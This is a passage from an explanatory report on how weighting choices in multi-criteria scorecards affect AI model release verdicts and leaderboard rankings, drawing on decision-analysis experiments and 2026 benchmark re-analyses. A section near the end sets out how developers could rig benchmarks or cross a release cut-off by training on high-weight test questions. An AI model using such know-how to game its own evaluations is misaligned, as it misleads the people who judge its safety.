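Other research does suggest that people's weights are pulled partway towards equality. Jacobi and Hobbs's results supported their theory that people adjust too little from equal weights. *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2022) describes an earlier experiment by Rezaei on a problem with known correct weights. Participants using SMART and swing weighting gave the less important criteria too much weight and the more important ones too little. The experiment avoids the usual problem that people's true preferences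 can't be observed, but estimating a correct answer from graphs may differ from deciding what one values.

Much of the remaining evidence comes from other tasks, such as dividing money among investments or probability among events, where people tend to start from an even split. However, Weber and colleagues found that the ratio between the largest and smallest weights grew considerably as the number of criteria increased, and people choosing a house often give a few criteria high weights and largely ignore the rest. These findings are consistent if people start from equal weights and move further from them in some decisions than in others.

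### Changing the range of a scale

Splitting a criterion also narrows the range of outcomes that each row covers, so people who ignore ranges will give the parts too much weight. Researchers have measured this problem, called range insensitivity, more precisely than splitting bias. If the span of a linear scale shrinks from R to r, the criterion's weight should be multiplied by r/R, as in the earlier rescaling of everyday harms. Researchers can score how much people adjust their weights on an index from 0 (no adjustment) to 1 (the full adjustment).

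Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people adjusted their weights too little for changes in attribute ranges under both methods tested. The bias was smaller when the researchers estimated weights by regression than when people stated ratios between criteria. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports von Nitzsch and Weber's index values as 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34, but describes the typical adjustment as half of what it should be.

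Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* compared three methods in two experiments. Monat reports that the index was 0.12 for direct ratings of importance, 0.62 for swing weighting and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-off questions. The questions that mention ranges therefore brought the weights much closer to a full adjustment, but none produced one.

On the invented scorecard, a model that answers 20% of hazardous biology requests gets 0 points. Suppose recent models all answer fewer than 10%, so an analyst moves the zero point to 10%. The invented model answers 9%, so its biology score falls from 55 to 10. If each criterion had 25 points of weight before, biology should now have 12.5. A cut-off of 65.7 preserves the old standard. The table applies the measured adjustments to the 12.5-point reduction in biology's weight, which simplifies how the index works.

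| Share of the required adjustment | Biology's points | Biology's weight | Composite | Verdict at 65.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 0.250 | 61.8 | Do not release |
| 0.12 (direct rating, Fischer) | 23.5 | 0.239 | 62.5 | Do not release |
| 0.34 (mean, von Nitzsch and Weber) | 20.8 | 0.217 | 64.0 | Do not release |
| 0.62 (swing weighting, Fischer) | 17.3 | 0.187 | 66.1 | Release |
| 0.78 (best trade-off result, Fischer) | 15.3 | 0.169 | 67.3 | Release |
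| Full | 12.5 | 0.143 | 69.1 | Release |

The correct verdict is to release, because neither the model nor the standard has changed. A committee that rated importance directly would probably reach the wrong verdict. Swing weighting gives the correct one, but by only 0.4 points.

Marttunen and colleagues report a real wind-farm decision in which one stakeholder gave one point of public acceptance, on a ten-point scale, seven times as much weight as a €117 million difference in investment costs. The stakeholder may have meant this, but more likely gave public acceptance more weight because it sounded more important than "costs", without considering the trade-off between those specific amounts.

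Monat concludes that analysts should stop asking people to adjust their weights, and should instead fix each scale's end points at the best and worst values the decision maker can imagine and use ordinary importance weights. In Monat's example, a buyer gives price 70% of the weight when choosing between three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the price scale runs from 0 to 10 over that $200 difference, the cheapest car wins easily, even though it is no better than the others on anything else. It still wins, by 5.1 to 4.9, with the weights Monat calculates for an index of 0.62. With a full adjustment, the most expensive car wins by a wide margin.

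Fixed scales would suit AI releases because the weights wouldn't need to change whenever a new model arrived. But Monat's method assumes that a person's sense of importance matches the chosen end points. Von Nitzsch and Weber tested a related idea by asking people for weights over the range they found intuitive, and those weights were no better than weights for other ranges. A committee using fixed scales would still have to get the first set of weights right.

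### The reference criterion in trade-off questions

Trade-off questions handle ranges best in these experiments, but the answers depend on which criterion serves as the reference. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) studied this in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, with 336 online participants from six European countries. The participants chose between imaginary apartments based on rent, commuting distance and distance to a shopping centre, and most ranked rent first.

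On an AI scorecard, the usual procedure would use the most important criterion, biological safety, as the reference. An assessor considers a full improvement in cyber safety, then imagines improving biological safety from its worst level until the two improvements seem equally valuable. Sun and colleagues predicted that people would show anchoring bias, staying too close to the number they start from. An assessor who stops too soon equates a full improvement in cyber safety with only a small improvement in biological safety, and so gives cyber safety too little weight.

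The error is reversed when the least important criterion is the reference. The assessor improves cyber from its worst level until the gain seems as valuable as a full improvement in everyday harms. If assessors stop too soon, they equate a small gain in cyber with that full improvement, so cyber's weight is too high. The average weights in the experiment differed in the predicted directions.

| Reference criterion | Most important | Middle | Least important |
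|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.592 | 0.272 | 0.135 |
| Least important | 0.553 | 0.331 | 0.116 |
| Both (best-worst trade-off) | 0.581 | 0.299 | 0.116 |

The average effect is modest, since moving 0.059 of weight between criteria can change the invented model's composite by at most 2.4 points. Some participants' weights changed far more, and one person's weight on the middle criterion differed by 0.66 between the two procedures. Sun and colleagues also used each participant's weights to rank the apartments in 100 simulated sets of five. Kendall's tau between the two single-reference rankings averaged 0.69, so they ordered roughly one and a half of the ten pairs in each set differently.

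The best-worst trade-off uses both kinds of question and finds the weights that best fit all the answers. Its rankings agreed better with each single-reference ranking (tau of 0.81 and 0.87) than the two agreed with each other. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the remedy works, but a compromise between two sets of answers will tend to fall between them anyway. The experiment had no correct weights to compare with the method's. It also didn't vary the starting level within a question, so the evidence that the reference matters is stronger than the evidence that anchoring is the reason.

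Rezaei and colleagues' experiment on SMART and swing weighting has the same limitation. Students chose a mode of transport, and the best-worst method gave more weight to their most important criteria and less to their least important ones than SMART or swing weighting did. That would be an improvement if the other two methods make weights too equal, as the experiment with known answers suggests, but more unequal weights aren't always more accurate. Rezaei invented the best-worst method and co-wrote both studies, so independent tests would be valuable.

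Using two references also takes longer. For n criteria, the usual trade-off procedure needs n − 1 comparisons and the best-worst version needs 2n − 3, so ten criteria require 17 comparisons instead of nine. Nobody knows whether the benefit persists with the extra effort that a long scorecard requires.

### Remedies and expertise

The largest measured improvement came from replacing direct ratings with swing weighting in Fischer's experiments. Researchers have not shown an effect that large from warnings or training.

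Warnings have had mixed results. Pöyhönen describes a test, reported in *There is hope in attribute weighting*, in which people who had learned more about the method showed less bias, but the groups were small and Pöyhönen calls the findings very preliminary. *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis* (Hämäläinen and Alaja, 2008) reports on instruction and training given to local residents and university students in a real case about regulating a lake and river system. According to Marttunen and colleagues' review, splitting bias appeared in both studies even among people who had been told to avoid it. Some of Hämäläinen and Alaja's students treated the task as a calculation and tried to make their numbers add up, which can remove the inconsistency without improving the judgement behind it.

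Jacobi and Hobbs offer a statistical correction. In the simple formula above, an analyst who knew λ could subtract the pull towards equal weights and recover the person's real weights. To estimate λ, the analyst has to ask the same person to weight differently structured lists. The correction's accuracy also depends on the theory's, and it would increase the error for someone whose weight on a criterion falls when the criterion is split.

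Other remedies are plausible but have less supporting evidence. Some analysts hide the rows until people have weighted the branches, so that a long branch doesn't look more important. Hämäläinen and Alaja suggest giving every branch a similar number of rows, and Marttunen and colleagues advise trying to simplify any list with more than fifteen rows. An AI developer could follow both suggestions without discarding any tests by combining the results in each domain into one score before anyone sets weights. But an average within a domain can hide a single alarming result, so the developer may need a gate there as well.

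None of these studies directly compares experts with students on splitting bias or range insensitivity, so it isn't clear that experts would do better. Students are often good with numbers but have little reason to think hard about an imaginary decision. The stakeholders and experts in the real applications had more at stake, but their weights still followed the structure of the list.

Research on related biases is mixed on whether expertise reduces them. Marttunen and colleagues cite a study of American retirement plans in which people with more expertise were less inclined to divide their money equally. Rezaei and colleagues list several experiments in which knowledgeable people were less prone to anchoring. But Sun and colleagues cite evidence of anchoring among emergency doctors, professional economic forecasters, and legal professionals whose sentencing decisions moved towards a number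 from a dice roll. Members of a release committee may also be experts in biology or computer security but have no practice at setting weights.

Pöyhönen recommends that analysts check for these biases during real decisions by asking what happens to the weights if a criterion is divided. A release committee could weight the four main criteria, and later weight a version that splits biology into three rows. If biology's total weight rises from 0.25 to 0.4, the members can discuss which figure they meant before they see how the choice affects the verdict.

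## Simulations and re-analyses of rankings outside AI

A committee that can't agree on weights can estimate what share of all possible sets of weights would lead to each verdict. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA), a method dating from 1998, does this by drawing weights at random many times and counting the verdicts. On the invented scorecard, 64% of all possible sets of weights lead to release. If everyone agrees that biology counts at least as much as cyber, cyber at least as much as loss of control, and loss of control at least as much as everyday harms, the share falls to 1.4%.

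### Drawing weights at random

A computer can draw four weights that sum to 1 by picking three random numbers between 0 and 1, sorting them, and using the lengths of the four gaps they create. If the numbers are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, and the invented model's composite is 71.1, so this draw counts as a release. This procedure makes every set of weights equally likely. With 10,000 draws, the estimated share has a standard error of about half a percentage point.

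A scorecard this small doesn't need random draws, because there is an exact formula. For four criteria with different scores and a cut-off T,

share that release = Σ (sᵢ − T)³ / Πⱼ≠ᵢ (sᵢ − sⱼ)

where the sum covers only the criteria that score above T. For the invented model these are loss of control at 80 and everyday harms at 95:

10³ / (25 × 18 × −15) + 25³ / (40 × 33 × 15) = −0.148 + 0.789 = 0.641

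SMAA's designers built it for choosing between options. *On generating utility functions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (Dias and Vetschera) describes the three results that the original version reports for each option. The acceptability index is the share of draws in which the option comes first. The central weights are the average of the sets of weights that put it first. The confidence factor is the probability that it comes first under its central weights. This probability can be less than 1 because the scores may be uncertain too.

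Central weights describe the kind of committee that would reach a given verdict on release. For the invented model, the weight sets that lead to release average 0.17 for biology, 0.20 for cyber, 0.30 for loss of control and 0.33 for everyday harms. The sets that block it average 0.39, 0.34, 0.16 and 0.11, close to the second committee's 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Someone who struggles to state exact weights may still recognise which average is closer to their own view.

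The central weights also explain why agreeing on the order has such a large effect. Most of the sets that lead to release weight everyday harms heavily. If everyday harms must rank last, its weight can't exceed 0.25, and it reaches 0.25 only when all four weights are equal. The 1.4% of sets that still lead to release are therefore all close to equal weights.

### Why a uniform draw is an assumption

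If a simulation makes every set of weights equally likely, it includes many sets that few committees would choose. With four criteria, half of all draws give a single criterion more than half of the total weight. An analyst could imitate direct rating by giving each criterion a random number of points from 0 to 100 and dividing by the total, which reduces that proportion to one draw in six.

The table shows the share of weight sets that would lead to the invented model's release under each way of drawing the weights. In the last three rows, all sets that meet the stated minimum are equally likely to be drawn.

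| How the analyst draws the weights | No agreement on order | Order agreed |
|---|---|---|
| All sets equally likely | 64% | 1.4% |
| Random points from 0 to 100, divided by the total | 73% | 7.3% |
| Every weight at least 0.1 | 74% | 6.5% |
| Every weight at least 0.15 | 84% | 22% |
| Every weight at least 0.2 | 99.6% | 96% |

The order in the last column is the same in every row, yet the share ranges from 1.4% to 96%. An opponent of the release could quote 1.4% and a supporter 96%, and both would have calculated correctly. A minimum weight of 0.2 is hard to defend as a description of how people weight criteria, since the lowest weight averaged 0.15 in the real applications with two to four main objectives that Marttunen and colleagues reviewed. A minimum of 0.1 is more plausible, and it still leaves the invented model little chance once the order is settled.

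These percentages are shares of the possible sets of weights, not of the people choosing them. If nine of a committee's ten members choose weights similar to the second committee's, 90% of the committee opposes release, regardless of what share of the possible sets would allow it. The 64% is also not the probability that the model is safe.

Random draws can introduce bias elsewhere in the scorecard. An analyst who is unsure how to convert raw results into points might draw the conversion at random as well, requiring only that a better result never gets fewer points. A common method is to draw one random number for each result in the data, sort the numbers, and assign them in order. Dias and Vetschera show that the points a result gets then depend on where the other results lie. In one of their examples, twelve results run from 0 to 100 but most are below 50, and in another most are above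 50. A result of 50 gets 82 points on average in the first case and 18 in the second. To avoid this, they set the value at the middle of the scale first, then at the middle of each half, and so on.

### Turning a ranking into weights

If a committee agrees only on the order of the criteria, an analyst can convert the order into numbers with a formula. The best known gives rank-order-centroid (ROC) weights, which are the average of all the sets of weights that fit the order. With n criteria, the one ranked i-th gets

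wᵢ = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/n)

With four criteria, every set of weights that fits the order is a mixture of four extreme sets: all the weight on biology, half each on biology and cyber, a third each on the top three, and a quarter on each. Averaging these four sets gives biology a weight of 0.521, the mean of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and gives the other three criteria 0.271, 0.146 and 0.063. With these weights, the invented model scores 63.0.

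Other formulas give flatter weights. Rank-sum weights are proportional to 4, 3, 2 and 1, the same as the second committee's weights. Rank-reciprocal weights are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The sum-reciprocal formula adds rank-sum and rank-reciprocal terms, and the equal-ratio formula makes each weight a fixed fraction of the one above it.

| Formula | Biology | Cyber | Loss of control | Everyday harms | Composite |
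|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-order centroid | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 | 63.0 |
| Rank reciprocal | 0.480 | 0.240 | 0.160 | 0.120 | 65.5 |
| Sum reciprocal | 0.436 | 0.273 | 0.182 | 0.109 | 65.8 |
| Rank sum | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 66.1 |
| Equal ratio of 0.716 | 0.385 | 0.276 | 0.198 | 0.141 | 67.5 |

All five formulas block the release at a cut-off of 70. At 65, only ROC weights would block it, so the outcome would depend on the choice of formula.

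Danielson (2023), in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, notes that ROC weights tend to favour the top criterion, sometimes overwhelmingly. Like the first row of the earlier table, ROC weights assume that all sets of weights that fit the order of the criteria are equally likely. They reasonably summarise a committee's views only if its members might hold very unequal weights.

### How often the formulas pick the right option

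Barron and Barrett (1996), in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, compared three of these formulas and called all of them "surprisingly efficacious" at finding the best option. ROC weights were the most accurate. Their work set the pattern for later simulations, and Danielson and Ekenberg (2016), in *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights for MCDM*, describe the procedure step by step:

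1. Draw a set of weights at random and treat it as the decision maker's "true" weights.
2. Draw a random score for every option on every criterion.
3. Keep only the order of the true weights, and use a formula to turn that order back into weights.
4. Record a hit if the formula's weights and the true weights put the same option first.

The hit rate is the share of simulated decisions that match the choice the decision maker's own weights would have produced. The simulation doesn't test whether that choice would turn out well in practice.

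Danielson and Ekenberg's own simulations covered 3 to 12 criteria and 3 to 15 options. When all sets of true weights were equally likely, ROC weights had reported hit rates of 79% to 90%. *Simple procedures of choice in multicriteria problems without precise information* (Sarabando and Dias, 2009) cites an earlier simulation with similar hit rates of 79% to 88%. When Danielson and Ekenberg instead drew random points and divided them by their total to get the true weights, their hit rates for ROC weights fell to between 73% and 87%.

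The first kind of draw favours ROC weights because they are by definition the average of the true weights it produces. *Weight approximations in multi-attribute decision models* (Roberts and Goodwin, 2002) used the second kind and found that rank-sum weights did better. *Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems* (Lakmayer and Danielson, 2025) ran a larger set of simulations, which show how the best method changes with the assumption about how true weights are drawn. Each pair of figures gives the hit rate when all sets of weights are equally likely, then the rate with random points.

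| Size of the decision | Rank-order centroid | Rank sum | Sum reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 criteria, 3 options | 90%, 87% | 88%, 89% | 89%, 89% |
| 6 criteria, 6 options | 85%, 80% | 80%, 87% | 83%, 85% |
| 9 criteria, 9 options | 84%, 76% | 76%, 87% | 81%, 83% |

The sum-reciprocal formula never outperforms the others by much, but the assumption affects it least. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* (Burk and Nehring, 2023) compared eight formulas with a large sample of weights that analysts had obtained from people in practice. Sum-reciprocal weights were the closest on average, an equal ratio of 0.716 was as good on three of the four measures, and ROC weights did relatively poorly. This is better evidence than another simulation, though it measures the distance between weights instead of the effect on decisions. If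 people's stated weights are too equal, as some experiments suggest, ROC weights also score worse in this comparison because they do not reproduce that bias.

Equal weights did much worse than any of these formulas. In one of Lakmayer and Danielson's tests with nine criteria and nine options, equal weights led to the right option 47% to 59% of the time, compared with 76% to 84% for sum-reciprocal weights. Jia, Fischer and Dyer (1998), in *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error*, also found equal weights clearly worse than weights based on rankings or ratios, even when people's judgements contained random errors. This doesn't contradict Dawes's findings about predicting outcomes, because the simulations assume that true weights exist and are usually unequal, so ignoring them is bound to reduce accuracy.

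Lakmayer and Danielson's results for an optimistic rule look like a mistake. The rule scores each option with the most favourable weights that fit the order, so the invented model would score 73 and be released. In their tests, its average hit rates were 34% with three options, 16% with six, 11% with nine and 8% with twelve, almost exactly what blind guessing would achieve. The rule should do better than chance, because an option with a high best case usually has a fairly high composite under other weights too.

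Hit rates may be lower in real decisions than in these simulations. The simulated scores are independent random numbers, so some options win easily. With three criteria and three options, one option is best on every criterion in 11% of cases, and any weights will then pick it. With fifteen options, this happens in only 0.4% of cases, which partly explains why the hit rate for ROC weights falls from 90% to 79%. In real decisions the criteria often conflict, as McClelland argued, and the weights then matter more.

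A hit rate also averages over many decisions, while a release committee decides on one model. For the invented model, ROC weights give the verdict "do not release". If the committee's true weights are equally likely to be any set that fits the order, there is a 98.6% chance that they give the same verdict. If the true weights come from random points, the chance is 92.7%. Both figures are higher than any hit rate in the table because the ROC composite is seven points below the cut-off.

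### When the ranking itself contains errors

The formulas above start from a correct ranking, but people can put criteria in the wrong order. Shkurina (2026), in *Does better weight estimation mean better decisions?*, simulated 4.8 million decisions between ten options to find out when such errors change the choice. Each simulated expert started from the correct order and then swapped neighbouring criteria with a probability of 10%, 25% or 40%. Swaps were more likely if the two true weights were within 0.05 of each other. The RANCOM formula then turned the resulting order into weights by counting how many other criteria each one outranked.

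The table shows how often the chosen option was the one ranked first under the true weights. The second combining rule, TOPSIS, ranks options higher when they are close to an imaginary option with the best score on every criterion and far from one with the worst score on every criterion.

| Criteria | Chance of a swap | Weighted average | TOPSIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 76% | 74% |
| 3 | 40% | 64% | 60% |
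| 10 | 10% | 75% | 70% |
| 10 | 40% | 70% | 64% |

Ranking errors did more damage when there were few criteria. When the chance of a swap rose from 10% to 40%, the weighted average did about 12 percentage points worse with three criteria, but less than 5 points worse with ten. This matters for AI scorecards that group many tests under a few headings, because putting two headings in the wrong order shifts a lot of weight. However, the experiments on splitting showed that long lists have problems too.

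Even with few ranking errors, about a quarter of the choices were wrong. Many of those mistakes probably come from guessing the sizes of the weights. In Danielson and Ekenberg's simulations with six criteria and twelve options, ROC weights based on a perfect ranking still missed the right option 19% of the time. When their simulated decision makers could also indicate how far apart neighbouring criteria were in importance, the average hit rate of the sum-reciprocal formula rose from 83% to 87%.

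More accurate weights don't always produce better decisions. In Shkurina's simulations with a 10% chance of a swap, the average error in a weight was 0.113 with three criteria and 0.033 with ten, yet the share of right choices was almost the same. The average weight was also smaller with ten criteria, 0.1 compared with 0.333, so the average error was about a third of the average weight in both cases. An error of 0.03 is minor for a criterion with a weight of 0.4 but serious for one with a weight of 0.05.

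Shkurina mainly wanted to test a correction in which the expert says whether each weight looks too high or too low and the software adjusts it by a preset amount. With the weighted average, the correction fixed 50% to 60% of the wrong choices and made only about 1% of the right ones wrong. Shkurina acknowledges that these figures are an upper limit, because the simulated expert always knew the correct direction. A committee member who reliably knew the direction would have less need for the correction.

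### Dividing the uncertainty between choices

Weights are only one of the choices behind a composite score, and an analyst can vary several at once to see which matters most. In variance-based sensitivity analysis, the analyst lists the defensible options for each choice, calculates the composite score for many combinations of them, and estimates how much of the variance in the results comes from each choice. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre use this method to test composite indices. It measures the influence of each choice with the same main effect that Paruolo and colleagues used for criteria.

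Suppose the developer of the invented model is undecided about the weights, the normalisation and the combining rule. The weights could be equal or 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Normalisation could leave the everyday harms score at 95 or use the range of existing models to rescale it to 71.4. The combining rule could be the weighted average or the geometric mean. These choices give eight possible composites, with both options for each choice assumed to be equally likely.

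| Weights | Score for everyday harms | Weighted average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 95 | 73.0 | 71.3 |
| Equal | 71.4 | 67.1 | 66.4 |
| Unequal | 95 | 66.1 | 64.9 |
| Unequal | 71.4 | 63.7 | 63.1 |

The eight composites have a variance of 10.8. They average 69.5 with equal weights and 64.5 with unequal weights, and two equally likely values that far apart have a variance of 6.3. The main effect of the weights therefore accounts for 6.3/10.8, or 58%, of the variance. By the same calculation, normalisation accounts for 32% and the combining rule for 3%. The remaining 7% comes from interactions, which arise when the effect of one choice depends on another. Here, rescaling everyday harms lowers the composite more under equal weights, because that criterion then has more weight.

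A second measure, the total effect, includes a choice's interactions as well as its main effect. In symbols, for a result Y and a choice X,

total effect = E[Var(Y | all choices except X)] / Var(Y)

If the developer settled everything except the weights, 65% of the variance would remain on average. The figure is 39% for normalisation and 3% for the combining rule. The three percentages add up to more than 100% because each interaction counts towards every choice involved in it.

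The method can also be applied to the verdict, with release counted as 1 and no release as 0. Only two of the eight combinations reach 70, and both use equal weights and the original score of 95. The weights account for a third of the variance in the verdict, normalisation for another third, and the interaction between them for the rest. The combining rule has no effect. A developer who looked only at the composite would conclude that the weights matter nearly twice as much as normalisation, but the two matter equally for the verdict.

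The result also depends on which options the analyst includes. If the analyst replaces the geometric mean with the harmonic mean, the only combination that passes is the weighted average with equal weights and the original score. The combining rule's main effect on the verdict then rises from zero to 14%, the same as for each of the other two choices, and interactions account for the remaining 57%. An analyst could make any choice look unimportant by including only options that give similar results.

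Part of normalisation's share in this example comes from keeping the old weights and cut-off after rescaling, which is an avoidable error. Analysts should therefore separate real disagreements, such as how much biology matters, from mistakes they could fix.

### Places in a ranking and distance from a cut-off

When analysts recompute a public ranking with new weights, they might expect the top and bottom places to be more stable than the middle. The middle is often less stable because more options have similar scores there. For example, suppose 100 options have normally distributed composite scores with a standard deviation of 10 points. An option that loses two points falls about eight places if it started in the middle of the ranking, but only about one if it started two standard deviations above the average.

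The pattern has exceptions. Equal weights changed the winner in Newman's re-ranking of cars. Changing the weights has little effect on any part of the ranking when an index's criteria are closely correlated, as in the Human Development Index. The top places are stable only if the leading options are well ahead of the rest or do well on nearly every criterion.

For a release verdict, the composite's distance from the cut-off matters, and crowding does not. The next table changes only the cut-off, keeping the invented model's scores fixed and treating all allowed sets of weights as equally likely.

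| Cut-off | Share of all weight sets that release | Share that release if the order is agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 98% | 82% |
| 65 | 86% | 27% |
| 70 | 64% | 1.4% |
| 75 | 39% | 0% |
| 80 | 17% | 0% |

With a cut-off of 60 or 75, a committee that agrees on the order of the weights can be fairly confident of its verdict without discussing their exact values. At 65 it can't, because more than a quarter of the sets of weights that fit its order lead to release and the rest lead to a block. The committee then also has to decide how much more biology matters than everyday harms.

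A formula that produces a single number can hide this problem. With ROC weights, the invented model scores 63.04 and would be released at a cut-off of 63, even though it would score below the cut-off under 51% of the sets of weights that fit the same order.

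## What happens when AI rankings and safety ratings are reweighted

In 2026, two research teams each tested an AI leaderboard by changing its weights. One leaderboard kept almost exactly the same order under every set of weights tried, while most of the alternative weights produced a different winner on the other. These leaderboards, like the safety ratings that other organisations publish, rank or grade models, companies or documents. None of them is a developer's release decision, but several come with enough data to show when new weights would change the order and when they would move a total across a cut-off.

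### A stable ranking and an unstable one

*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on 800 financial questions that require fetching data with outside tools. It scored each model by taking a plain average of nine metrics, such as whether the model chose the right tools, avoided duplicate requests and gave a correct final answer. When other weights were tried, Kendall's tau between the new ranking and the original never fell below 0.974. Thirteen models form 78 pairs, so at most one pair changed order under any of these weightings. For example, giving equal weight to each of the four groups of metrics only swaps Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, which were 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1.

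The unstable ranking comes from a competition to build AI agents that plan and carry out maintenance work on industrial equipment. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports that 149 teams registered and 11 received a full ranking. The organisers weighted the planning track at 40% and the execution track at 60%. Within each track, they gave a weight of 0.6 to results on public test scenarios, 0.3 to results on hidden scenarios, and 0.1 to t-match, a measure of semantic similarity.

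Patel and colleagues recalculated the ranking for 80 combinations of execution weight and t-match scale. The official winner stayed first in only 44% of them. Kendall's tau with the official ranking averaged 0.61, which means about 11 of the 55 pairs of teams were in the opposite order.

The two results are measured somewhat differently, because 0.974 is a minimum and 0.61 is an average, and Patel and colleagues varied a scale as well as a weight. But the published scores also show real differences between the two leaderboards.

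| | FinTrace | AssetOpsBench |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of first place over second, in points out of 100 | 3.8 | 0.23 |
| Correlation between two main components | 0.94 (tool choice and judged quality) | 0.10 (planning and execution) |
| Kendall's tau with the original ranking | at least 0.974 | 0.61 on average |

The winning team in AssetOpsBench had a tiny lead. It was better at execution and the runner-up was better at planning, so the runner-up would have won if execution had carried less than about 56% of the weight instead of 60%. The organisers chose 60% because they considered execution harder and more relevant to real use. That is a reasonable argument for giving execution more weight than planning, but not for choosing 60% over 55%. Third and fourth place were only 0.001 points apart.

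A lead this small could also be due to luck. Each track had 11 public scenarios and 11 hidden ones. Solving one more hidden planning scenario would have added 1.09 points to a team's total, nearly five times the winning margin. Public and hidden execution scores had a rank correlation of −0.13 across 13 teams, so success on one set of execution scenarios didn't predict success on the other.

FinTrace's rankings were stable partly because its metrics were correlated. A model that chose the right tools usually also reasoned and answered better, so shifting weight between those metrics changed little. Claude Opus 4.6 came first and did at least as well as second-placed Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all nine metrics, so no weights could reverse their order. Third-placed GPT-5.4 had the best score for correct final answers, but it would come first only if that metric's share of the total weight rose from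 11% to about 48%.

The two efficiency metrics are the exception. Qwen-3.5-9B, the weakest model overall, got perfect scores on both because it called very few tools. It would rank first only if those two metrics had about 95% of the weight, so this ranking is safe from the distortion. A scorecard with more efficiency metrics would be more vulnerable to it.

The third difference is an error of scale. In AssetOpsBench, t-match ran from 0 to 1 while the public and hidden scores ran from 0 to 100, so t-match added at most 0.05 points to either track despite its stated weight of 10%. Multiplying t-match by 100 to match the other scores moves the runner-up to first place and swaps third and fourth.

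Errors in the scores themselves can also reorder a crowded ranking. In *Not All Attention Is Equal*, Singh (2026) scored 21 attention methods, the techniques language models use to relate parts of a text to one another, from 1 to 10 on three criteria. When Singh randomly changed the scores by up to one point, the average method moved by more than one place in 67–70% of trials. Rankings based on randomly drawn scores were just as unstable, so the instability probably arises because many methods are crowded onto a short scale.

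### The same ranking with a different verdict

Verdicts based on FinTrace's scores could change even though its ranking is stable. An AI judge rated six of the nine metrics from 1 to 5. The published totals show that Cao and colleagues divided these ratings by five, so the worst possible rating still earned 0.2. Stretching the scale so that a rating of 1 earns 0 keeps all 13 models in the same order but lowers every total.

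| Model | Published total | Total if the worst rating earns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.750 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.737 | 0.679 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.688 | 0.623 |

With a cut-off of 0.7, three models would pass on the published scale and one on the stretched scale, even though both scales rank the models in the same order (Kendall's tau is 1). FinTrace has no cut-off, so the difference doesn't matter for its purpose.

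### How few tests can change first place

A developer can also change a ranking by improving its model on selected tests. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on for it to rank first. They used the mathematics of bribery in elections, treating each task as a voter and each model as a candidate. Training a model on a task's own questions is like bribing that voter to rank the model first.

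If the leaderboard uses a plain average of m tasks, the calculation is simple. The developer lists how much the model could gain on each task, starts with the largest gain, and continues until

sum of gains ≥ m × (leader's average − model's average)

Gordienko and colleagues assumed that training on a task raises the model's score there to 100% and changes nothing else. They applied this assumption to two public leaderboards, MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects, 22 models) and BIG-Bench Hard (24 reasoning tasks, 4,507 models). The table shows the number of tasks needed for the median model.

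| How the leaderboard combines tasks | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority of tasks in each pair of models | 29 | 12 |
| Average win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

A model's win rate on a task is the share of models it matches or beats. Win rates are harder to manipulate than a plain average because a large gain on a task the model did poorly on counts only for the rivals it overtakes. If a model goes from 30% to 100% on one task, a plain average counts all 70 points, which can make up for slightly lower scores on many other tasks.

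These figures are typical of all the models, including many that start far behind, but a few models need much less help. On MMLU, 14% of the models could reach first place by training on five subjects or fewer when ranked by plain average, compared with 5% when ranked by win rate. The assumptions favour the developer, because training on leaked questions may only partly raise a score and may make the model worse at other tasks.

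The same reasoning works for a cut-off. If Gᵢ is the possible gain on criterion i, the model passes once the sum of wᵢGᵢ reaches the distance to the cut-off. The invented model scores 66.1 with the second committee's weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so it needs 3.9 more points. It could get them from a gain of 9.75 points on biology alone, 13 on cyber or 19.5 on loss of control, but a perfect score on everyday harms would add only half a point. Developers therefore have most to gain from training to the test on the criteria with the most weight, and outside evaluators have most reason to keep the questions for those criteria secret.

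Ranking by win rate is the method most resistant to reweighting, but a release committee can't use it to judge a single model because a win rate requires rivals. On leaderboards, adding or removing one model can also change the order of the others. Partly for this reason, HELM, Stanford's testing project, which originally used win rates, chose average scores for a new leaderboard in 2025.

### New tests and new weights in a capability index

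A leaderboard's operator can change the tests and the weights at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which of them caused a change in the results. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models independently, did this in October when it launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index. The index measures capability, not safety. In the previous version, the best open model was 3 points behind the leader. In version 5 it was 12 points behind. (Open models are ones whose developers let anyone download their trained parameters. These parameters are also called weights, but they have nothing to do with the weights on a scorecard.)

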